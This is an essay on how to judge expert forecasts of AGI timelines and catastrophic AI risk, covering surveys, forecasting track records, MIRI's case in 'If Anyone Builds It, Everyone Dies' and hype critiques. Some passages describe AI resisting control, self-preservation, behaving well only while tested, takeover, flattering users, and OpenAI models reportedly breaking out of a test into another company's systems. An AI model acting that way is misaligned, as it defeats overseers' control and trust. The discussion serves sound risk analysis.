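A writer can always find an expert who agrees with him, so surveys are a better test of the claim that "experts agree", provided the right people answer them.

One early survey shows how much results can depend on who answers. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom collected 170 replies in 2012 and 2013, but *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 came from their list of leading AI researchers. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI and also had the highest response rate. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than colleagues who work on specific applications, such as software that reads mammograms.

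*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey from the autumn of 2023. The researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curves reached even odds in 2047 for machines doing every task and in 2116 for machines doing every occupation.

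An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates experts gave for tasks and for occupations should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are far apart. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others on truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have reminded people of obstacles.

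The form of the question mattered too. Researchers who were given years and asked how likely AI was to reach the tasks milestone by then put even odds 34 years away. Those who were given probabilities and asked for the matching years put even odds 17 years away. The survey's answers were also inconsistent. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one with a million-dollar prize, but only 24 years to do every task, including solving such problems. They seem to have answered each question separately rather than from one settled picture of the future.

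The averaged curve also gave a 10 percent chance that machines would do every task by 2027. A journalist could truthfully write from this one survey either that experts think such AI may arrive next year or that they think it will probably take until the middle of the century.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. It also includes superforecasters, most of whom scored in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

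Those two dates are estimates of when more than half the panel would agree that an AI system has reached a demanding milestone. The system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote describes the milestone differently, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition sets a higher standard for each task but does not require success in every occupation.

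The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Treating the medians as if they were one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 percent, and even odds come in the late 2050s. The same calculation gives a 20 percent chance by 2039. A one-in-five chance within 13 years may be reason enough for a government to prepare, and a newspaper that prints only "2050" hides it.

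| Who answered | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI authors, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats most top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
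| Participants in a survey on AI progress in 2025 | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who volunteer to forecast AI's progress follow it closely, but they may do so because they already expect a lot from it.

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, published a survey that sceptics often cite. Of 475 researchers, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who holds this view could still expect a new approach to succeed soon. The survey is also getting old. In October 2026, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cited it beside a report that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast in January, though by October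 Kokotajlo had moved it earlier twice.

### What surveys say about danger

Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent on two versions of the question and 10 percent on a third. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that followed were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Such headlines make the median of widely varying answers sound like a shared belief. On one version the mean was 16 percent, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

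Only 15 percent of the researchers replied, and critics suspected that the worried ones were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, which makes it unlikely that campaigners produced the result.

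The 5 percent figure may not be an accurate measurement of the risk. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen examples of very unlikely events. Specialists' estimates may vary less, but someone who has hardly thought about extinction may say "5 percent" to mean "small, but not zero". Grace says the figures are rough and recommends studying the dangers more carefully over acting on the exact numbers.

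In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, to find out what lies behind experts' views on AI risk. About one in ten of the people he emailed took part. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that its makers could always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

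Field's best-known finding is that 78 percent of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (his tables have 77). But 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. These figures add up to about 119 percent, so at least 19 percent of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Many experts evidently think their colleagues should take catastrophic risks seriously, but don't think AGI is close. Only 27 percent thought existing methods could produce AGI.

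Only 21 percent of Field's respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It is the usual name for Bostrom's point about resources and being switched off. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. But the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since worried people may be more likely to read about safety. Field also had respondents read a passage by Russell, Joy or Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article, and none of these clearly changed their minds.

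Experts who worry about AI differ on which risks concern them most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each picked their three greatest concerns for the years to 2030 from a list of 24. Only 27 percent picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

Opinion about how fast AI should advance may have shifted more. In 2023, 35 percent of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said that faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

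### How good the forecasts have been

Experts' recent forecasts of AI have been wrong mostly because they were too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the million-dollar prize problems. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, 28 years ahead of that date. The proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Experts had also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of them gave an 81 percent chance of such a solution by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30 percent.

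The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made similar errors. Its median expert thought the best AI would score 33 percent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time. In the spring of 2026, the panel expected AI's time horizon at 80 percent success to reach three to four hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a measurement of just over three hours.

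Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. He finds company leaders a little too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. AI Forecast Ledger is harsher on well-known figures, marking as missed four of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, including ones by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The two assessments are compatible because the Ledger selects the most prominent predictions and counts those that come true late as missed.

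The panel's date of 2050 may also be too late, but a record of predicting test scores is weak evidence of when AI will be able to do everyone's work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups disagree about what happens after the tests, so test results cannot yet show which group is right.

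### Why experts disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast to find the source of disagreements about AI. They used several language models to break down 1,943 conclusions into the premises behind them, and compared arguments on opposite sides. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about current facts.

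LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people will be able to recover from AI failures, though both regard human extinction as unacceptable and describe today's AI in much the same way. LeCun expects gradual progress that leaves time to develop countermeasures, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and argues that keeping them safe forever would mean never making a mistake. Because they disagree about recovery, a new test score gives neither much reason to change his mind.

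Podcast guests are not a fair sample of researchers, and the method captures only the reasons people give in public. But Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months and reached a similar conclusion, and that the experts hardly converged. Asking an expert what would have to happen for the danger to become real is more useful to a lay reader than asking for a single number.

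### Witnesses who work for the companies

The people who know most about the newest models usually work for the companies that build them. In July 2026 more than 1,000 of them, including Amodei, signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help slow the release of the most advanced models. Hsiao's *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (2026) described a more conditional request, for an international framework that could slow development if the risks grew faster than human oversight.

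Experts who work at AI companies have seen systems that outsiders have not, but many also own shares in their employers. Telling the public that a product may soon change the world can help to sell it, and some critics dismiss these experts' warnings as marketing. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that several chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. A rule that bound every company would also have held back their competitors.

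The same interest can keep people quiet. Hinton did not sign the pause letter of March 2023 because he did not want to criticise Google while he worked there. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and the company dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. Nobody can count the warnings that such agreements prevented, so public warnings may make insiders seem more or less worried than they are.

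Courts tend to give more weight to statements that harm the speaker, and readers can weigh each claim the same way. An employee who calls a model brilliant is helping the employer, but one who reports that the company failed to control it probably is not, and one who resigns to say so has given something up. Outsiders have interests as well. LeCun worked for Meta when he made his best-known attacks on the warnings, and he later founded a company built on a rival approach to AI. Safety researchers depend on funders who share their concern.

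A claim is more credible when people with opposite interests agree on it than when it rests on one person's word. It also helps when outsiders can examine the evidence insiders rely on, as METR did at Anthropic, although Anthropic still decided how much of it the public could see.

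## Handling uncertainty and past failed predictions

Experts have publicly predicted human-level AI before, and they were wrong. Writers who now say it could arrive within years have to deal with that record, and few claim to be certain. Most argue that advanced AI might come soon and that this possibility is reason enough to act. Whether readers should accept this argument depends partly on what the earlier predictions were and how much their failure proves.

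### What the early researchers predicted

In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years later. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many such statements to their sources and found that people often exaggerate them. Simon's sentence comes from a passage about which jobs would remain, and he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work, some problem-solving and face-to-face service. The prediction is less extravagant in context, but the machines of 1980 still fell far short of it.

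Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

The most quoted prediction may have been made up. Darrach (1970) reported in the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also described the robot, Shakey, rolling from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who helped lead the project, said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach and that many of his quotations were imaginary or out of context.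 Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser could not establish what Minsky believed in 1970. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that catalogues failed predictions, nevertheless lists the quotation as fact.

Opinion at the time was also more divided than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent correctly expected it to take more than 50 years.

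The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. In a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three from 1971 to 1992. Researchers remembered their earlier embarrassment. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior scientists warned their field that expectations were too high. The collection is a poor sample, because about 70 percent of it comes from three groups of people, and because scientists who expect little progress seldom publish a date. The collection gives little support to the joke that AI has always been twenty years away.

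### Errors in the other direction

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that people tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative". He was wrong about the decades that followed, but right about the most recent one. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer would need about ten more years to beat the top professionals, but Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in two. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years.

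| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion (Simon, 1957) | By 1967 | 1997 |
| Machines can do any work a person can (Simon, 1960) | By 1980 | Not yet |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, 1962) | 1978 | Not by 1978 |
| Program beats a top Go professional (Coulom, 2014) | About 2024 | 2016 |
| AI solves a problem on the level of the million-dollar prize problems (median AI researcher, 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |

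Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has overestimated some technologies and underestimated others. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, lists his early failed predictions, including that nanotechnology would soon wipe out humanity and that his own team would build AGI before 2010. His original AGI forecast was more tentative, giving a range of 2005 to 2020 that he called "only a guess". Yudkowsky also doubted for years that neural networks would lead anywhere. Yet he later bet the researcher Paul Christiano that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad sooner than Christiano expected, and Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* records that he won.

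Because past predictions have erred in both directions, they are a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to move it later. Someone might still want to correct for enthusiasm. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he allowed. Multiplying Amodei's "1–2 years" by four gives four to eight years, which is still too short for a government that needs ten years to prepare.

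### What "crying wolf" claims

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI is near, and then hears experts warn that it is. If it is near, such warnings appear 90 percent of the time. If it isn't, they still appear 50 percent of the time, because people raise false alarms. By Bayes' rule the new probability is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31

or 31 percent. If warnings are equally common either way, the answer is 20 percent, exactly where the reader began.

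The "crying wolf" objection is that experts warn about equally often whether advanced AI is near or far off, so a warning carries no information. Even if that is true, a warning doesn't count against AI being near. It would do so only if experts warned more often when AI was far off, which is hard to believe. People who conclude from experts' past errors that advanced AI isn't coming make the same mistake as the villagers in Aesop's fable, who took the boy's unreliable shouting to mean there was no wolf when there was one.

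History gives some idea of the false-alarm rate. If researchers had announced every year since 1956 that human-level AI was near, the rate would be close to 100 percent and the objection would succeed. But they were mostly quiet for two decades after the early 1970s. With a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the same warning would raise the reader's estimate to 53 percent. The rate also differs from person to person. Yudkowsky has been warning for more than twenty years and would probably be doing so whether or not AI was close, so his latest warning adds little evidence. Hinton's warning was better evidence because he gave none for most of his career.

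The objection also applies only to testimony. METR's measurements are a separate kind of evidence, and their weight depends on how likely such results would be if advanced AI were still far away. Early successes can mislead too. Muehlhauser cites a 1982 Fortune article that described the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a simple system which works is the first step towards an intelligent machine. Shakey was an early success, but little progress followed for a long time. Today's models have improved many times in a row, which is better evidence, though it doesn't rule out a long stall before advanced AI.

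### Acting on a modest probability

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues for acting before we know when transformative AI will arrive. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. Experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt, but the mayor can't plan only for that outcome. Ord gives transformative AI about the same chance of arriving within five years. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from three years to a hundred. He thinks it is a mistake to wait for more certainty, since it will probably come only when the events are under way and only crude responses are left.

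The argument has a simple form. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that some measure removes, and C the measure's cost. Acting is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

If there is a 5 percent chance of losing one year of the world's economic output, roughly $110 trillion, then a programme that cuts that risk by a tenth is worth up to $550 billion. This argument doesn't require believing that the disaster is likely or that it would kill everyone. Long preparation times strengthen the case for acting early. If inspectors need eight years to set up a system for tracking AI chips, a government that is sure advanced AI is twenty years away can wait twelve years to start, but one that thinks it could take anywhere from three to thirty years is already too late if it arrives in less than eight.

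Persuasive writers usually focus on p and L and take r for granted, even though a measure may do nothing or make matters worse. Ord gives the example of American export controls on advanced chips, which the White House designed with short timelines in mind. If transformative AI doesn't come until 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead.

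Critics have long suspected that the argument depends on multiplying an enormous loss by a minute probability. If L includes everyone who might ever live, almost any p will justify almost any cost. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected in 2015 that nobody could tell whether work on AI safety had one chance in 10^15 of succeeding or one in 10^50. *A Response to Matthews on AI Risk* answers that people who are uncertain about a claim should put its probability nearer to 50 percent, and that Matthews had mistaken deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. This is right for a single claim but gives too high a probability for a chain of them. Five independent claims at 50 percent each have about a 3 percent chance of all being true, though that is still trillions of times larger than Matthews's numbers. His worry has more force for r, because one donor or one letter to a senator might have a minute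 effect.

A harder problem is deciding which predicted catastrophes to take seriously, since AI is only one of many. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander argues that it is difficult to put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade below 5 or 10 percent. He admits that people make similar claims about falling sperm counts, dying insects, collapsing birth rates and runaway warming, and that he mostly ignores them. Treating every such claim as an emergency can do great harm, as when fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, but someone who ignored them all would have been unprepared for Covid. Alexander relies on practical judgment rather than a rule to tell the cases apart, and suggests that a superintelligence would be especially hard to deal with after the fact.

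People will also die while AGI is delayed. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that everyone alive will die anyway and thinks AGI is the only plausible way to prevent it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of the world's population. Suppose AGI would end those deaths on the day it arrived and only people now alive matter. A year's delay would then be worth it only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Both assumptions favour Decker, because cures take time to test and deliver, and most people care whether there are future generations. Still, the calculation shows why the argument from modest odds supports some measures much better than others. Tracking chips or testing models costs little and leaves governments free to change course, whereas a worldwide halt needs a far larger benefit to justify it.

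Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, offers a way to argue for preparing for advanced AI without settling when it will arrive. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought human-level AI might come in 10 to 20 years and wanted to start preparing, since safety research and international agreements could take decades. People with "long timelines" saw no sign of it coming in the next 30 years and thought preparation was a waste of time. Toner (2025) observes in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that the forecasts of industry leaders and traditional sceptics now range from about three to twenty years. Sceptics therefore now expect human-level AI about as soon as people with short timelines once did, and by the logic of the earlier debate they should want to prepare.

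Toner's argument persuades anyone who accepts that premise about the sceptics, but her range of dates reflects the people she follows. In the forum thread *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a reader described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. One answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but added that people in technology might not know physics. Surveys also give later dates than Toner's range, though even a median of 2050 falls within the 30 years in which the old sceptics expected no advanced AI.

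### Putting a number on it

Many writers express their uncertainty as a probability, and they usually call the probability of catastrophe p(doom). Alexander puts his below 25 percent. In 2023 Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, said his was probably between 10 and 90 percent. A range that wide can still be useful, because if a 10 percent risk is enough to justify a policy, nobody needs to narrow the range before adopting it.

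p(doom) estimates are hard to compare because speakers seldom specify the event, the period or the conditions. Hinton has said that 10 percent over 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, but on another occasion he said he actually thinks the risk is more than 50 percent. The lower figure may take into account colleagues who disagree with him. MIRI's figure of over 90 percent applies only if governments do not step in. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company builds superintelligence with current methods within 20 years, and a 90 percent chance of extinction if one does. Their p(doom) for the period is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent, but a headline could accurately report their opinion as either "27 percent" or "90 percent".

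Predicted dates can also mislead the public. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was more likely to arrive in 2028 than in any other year, but gave only a 27 percent chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord thinks a politician who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and that this would be a better summary than "four years". Academics may name a year as their median, but most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". Ord expects some complaints in 2027, because many people have heard of *AI 2027* and many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

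### Arguing for near-certainty

MIRI rejects the cautious style. Alexander writes that when he asked why he should fund it over more conventional groups, it answered "moral clarity". MIRI makes its case in *The Problem* and, for a wider public, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the book's title literally, as its thesis.

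MIRI argues that AI won't stop at human ability. Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. An AI that can complete long, difficult projects must also keep working towards an objective when something gets in its way, as a chess program does, whether or not it feels anything. But developers can't choose the objective. They "grow" a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goal the model has. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they came to love ice cream and use contraception, and MIRI expects training to miss its target in the same way.

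Like Bostrom, MIRI thinks that almost any objective would bring a superintelligence into conflict with people over resources and control, and it expects the superintelligence to win. It pictures something at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal, or nearly two centuries of thought a week, though it grants that experiments would slow them down. MIRI also thinks humanity would get only one attempt, because an AI too weak to take over has every reason to behave well, so testing it reveals little about one that could. MIRI concludes that the world should stop developing advanced AI until scientists agree it is safe to continue. As a first step, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the chips and confining advanced work to a few monitored sites. The book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of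 the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

Neither text relies on a particular date. *The Problem* says that AI more capable than any human could be built within a year or two, and that it would be moderately surprising if it took two decades. The book predicts only that someone will build it eventually.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller, but many of those who praised it endorsed a milder claim than its thesis. Bengio, for example, wrote that exploring these possibilities helps bring critical risks to light (quoted in *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*). Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review*, agreed with the thesis after adding the word "probably". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* found the argument urgent but "not well developed", and Transformer said the book should be a wake-up call but called it a chore to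 read.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, asks how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would win, and what people will do in the meantime. Unlike evolution, AI training has engineers who can pause it, run tests and change course. Weaker AIs might also help make stronger ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Kraus finds this too sweeping, since an AI may be able to help without being capable of killing everyone.

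There is now some evidence on Kraus's third question. The book tells a story about an AI called Sable that can solve the Riemann hypothesis but undergoes no real safety testing, in a world without meaningful regulation. Kraus thought this seriously implausible. When an AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis eleven months later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had already signed a petition about slowing down, and METR had spent weeks inside Anthropic. People were aware of the risks by then, but they had continued developing AI, and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems.

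The sharpest dispute is about how quickly AI will improve. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, argues that the book's argument depends on AI leaping from below human ability to far above it, and that the book barely defends this assumption. If progress is gradual, she argues, researchers can learn from each generation of AI and will have more than one attempt at making it safe. She adds that Yudkowsky's conclusions haven't changed since 2008, even though he expected then that programmers would write AI by hand and now cites the fact that they don't as a reason for alarm.

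Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument needs no sudden leap, and that Sable can't improve itself much until it has already won. He compares the situation to an asteroid that humanity has only one chance to deflect, even if engineers have learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft. Collier conceded in the comments that her wording had been too extreme, but maintained that the story makes sense only with a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it.

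Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't provide a second chance after a fatal mistake. But engineers who get only one attempt and have plenty of relevant practice often succeed, as many space missions have. To show that failure is nearly certain, MIRI has to establish that practice on weaker systems won't carry over, or that the problem is too hard for any amount of practice to be enough. Harms leans towards the second view, but admits in *Max Harms's Shortform* that the comparison with evolution, which provides much of its support, has limited value.

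Near-certainty is also hard to justify when an argument has several steps. If five independent steps are each 90 percent likely, the conclusion is 59 percent likely. To reach 95 percent, each step has to be about 99 percent likely. MIRI answers that many different routes lead to the same disaster. It compares an AI's possible goals to lottery tickets, which either win or lose but not with even odds, and says nearly all of them are losing tickets. The comparison assumes that goals come out more or less at random. Collier points out that companies train their models on human writing, and that when chatbots misbehave, by flattering users for example, the motive is usually easy to understand. MIRI replies that training shapes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying goals unknown. Researchers can partly test that claim on existing models, which somewhat weakens the complaint, quoted in *Mechanize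 Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, that the book offers no theory that data could refute.

Both styles appear in an exchange between the philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who answered him in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger argued that nobody could be more than 90 percent confident in all the assumptions an optimist needs, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance that racing to superintelligence ruins the world. MacAskill replied that the book does not argue for a 10 percent chance of ruin. He said he knew of nobody who believed both that the risk was 10 percent and that only a global moratorium could reduce it.

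## Rival descriptions: hype, normal technology and distraction

MacAskill and Bensinger disagree about how to respond to superintelligence, but both treat it as a real prospect. Other critics doubt the prospect, or think the talk about it does harm whether or not it is true. Some call such talk hype that brings AI companies money and influence. Others expect AI to bring great change, but slowly, as electricity did.

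### Hype

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argued that because the goal is so vague and so large, people put it ahead of everything else and excuse almost any harm done in pursuing it. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data centres' emissions, arguing that people won't organise themselves to stop climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it.

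The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made a similar case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). A short version, *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), argues that the term "AGI" helps executives avoid accountability for the private and public money they take. They write that promises of AGI helped motivate the Stargate data-centre project and a bill, passed by the US House of Representatives, to stop states regulating AI for ten years.

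The theoretical paper *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such promises could last. Ordinary hype forms around a product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so hardly anyone can check the promise now. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it. Four concern what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international power, human survival and ethics.

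This suits venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay enormously. Suppose an investor gives a company one chance in 50 of being worth $20 trillion one day, and otherwise expects it to be worth nothing. The expected value is

0.02 × $20 trillion = $400 billion

which is more than the $300 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in April 2025. The investor doesn't have to think AGI is likely, as long as nobody can show that the chance is much smaller than one in 50. Ord's argument for preparing early has the same form, with a large loss in place of a large profit.

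These critics argue that warnings advertise AI much as promises do, because an AI that could end humanity would have to be extremely powerful. The AI Now Institute adds that such warnings encourage the idea of an arms race with China, which strengthens the case for helping American companies. O'Sullivan argues that leaders who cast themselves as humanity's guardians invite deference, which lets them ask for a lot of money, little regulation and the power to decide for everyone else. He also thinks a forecast of "five to 20 years" is convenient for them, since it is close enough to justify investment now but too distant for anyone to hold them to it. From the political right, David Sacks and President Trump have also accused people of manufacturing panic about AI.

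Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that warnings attract investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the warnings. They point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Warnings are also a risky way to sell something, because they invite regulation. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so this reply is not from a neutral party either.)

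The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks, because a company can gain from describing its AI as dangerous. An AI that could break into a bank is probably also very good at programming, whereas making a cigarette deadlier doesn't make it better. This makes it plausible that the warnings are marketing, but evidence for that has to be something that would be less likely if the speaker were sincere. Warning the public while raising money is not enough, because a sincere founder who thought rivals were less careful would do the same.

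The timing of predictions would be better evidence. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that shifts in predicted dates often reflect funding cycles, but the paper doesn't test this by comparing the dates of predictions with those of funding rounds. Another test is what people do when their stated beliefs conflict with profit. O'Sullivan cites November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. The episode shows that a safety-minded board could not overrule the company's main investor and its staff. It is weaker evidence about sincerity, because employees could have feared AI and still thought Altman the best person to build it.

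Some evidence that people at the AI companies are sincere comes from one of their critics. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies negligent, but says that the more he talks to people connected with them, the more he believes that a real commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their behaviour. Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI, which put his shares at risk, also suggests sincerity. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that leaving proves he disagreed with the company about something serious, but not that he had stopped relying on its assumptions. That is correct, so a costly resignation is good evidence of what someone believes but poor evidence that the belief is true.

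Part of the hype account is now out of date. In 2025 the AI Now Institute endorsed the view that AI cannot create anything, only remix what people have made. That view is hard to defend now that AI has produced new mathematical proofs this year. Amodei had promised in 2024 that AI would, among other things, be able to prove unsolved theorems. Critics who count both promises and warnings as marketing should explain what a sincere company would have said instead.

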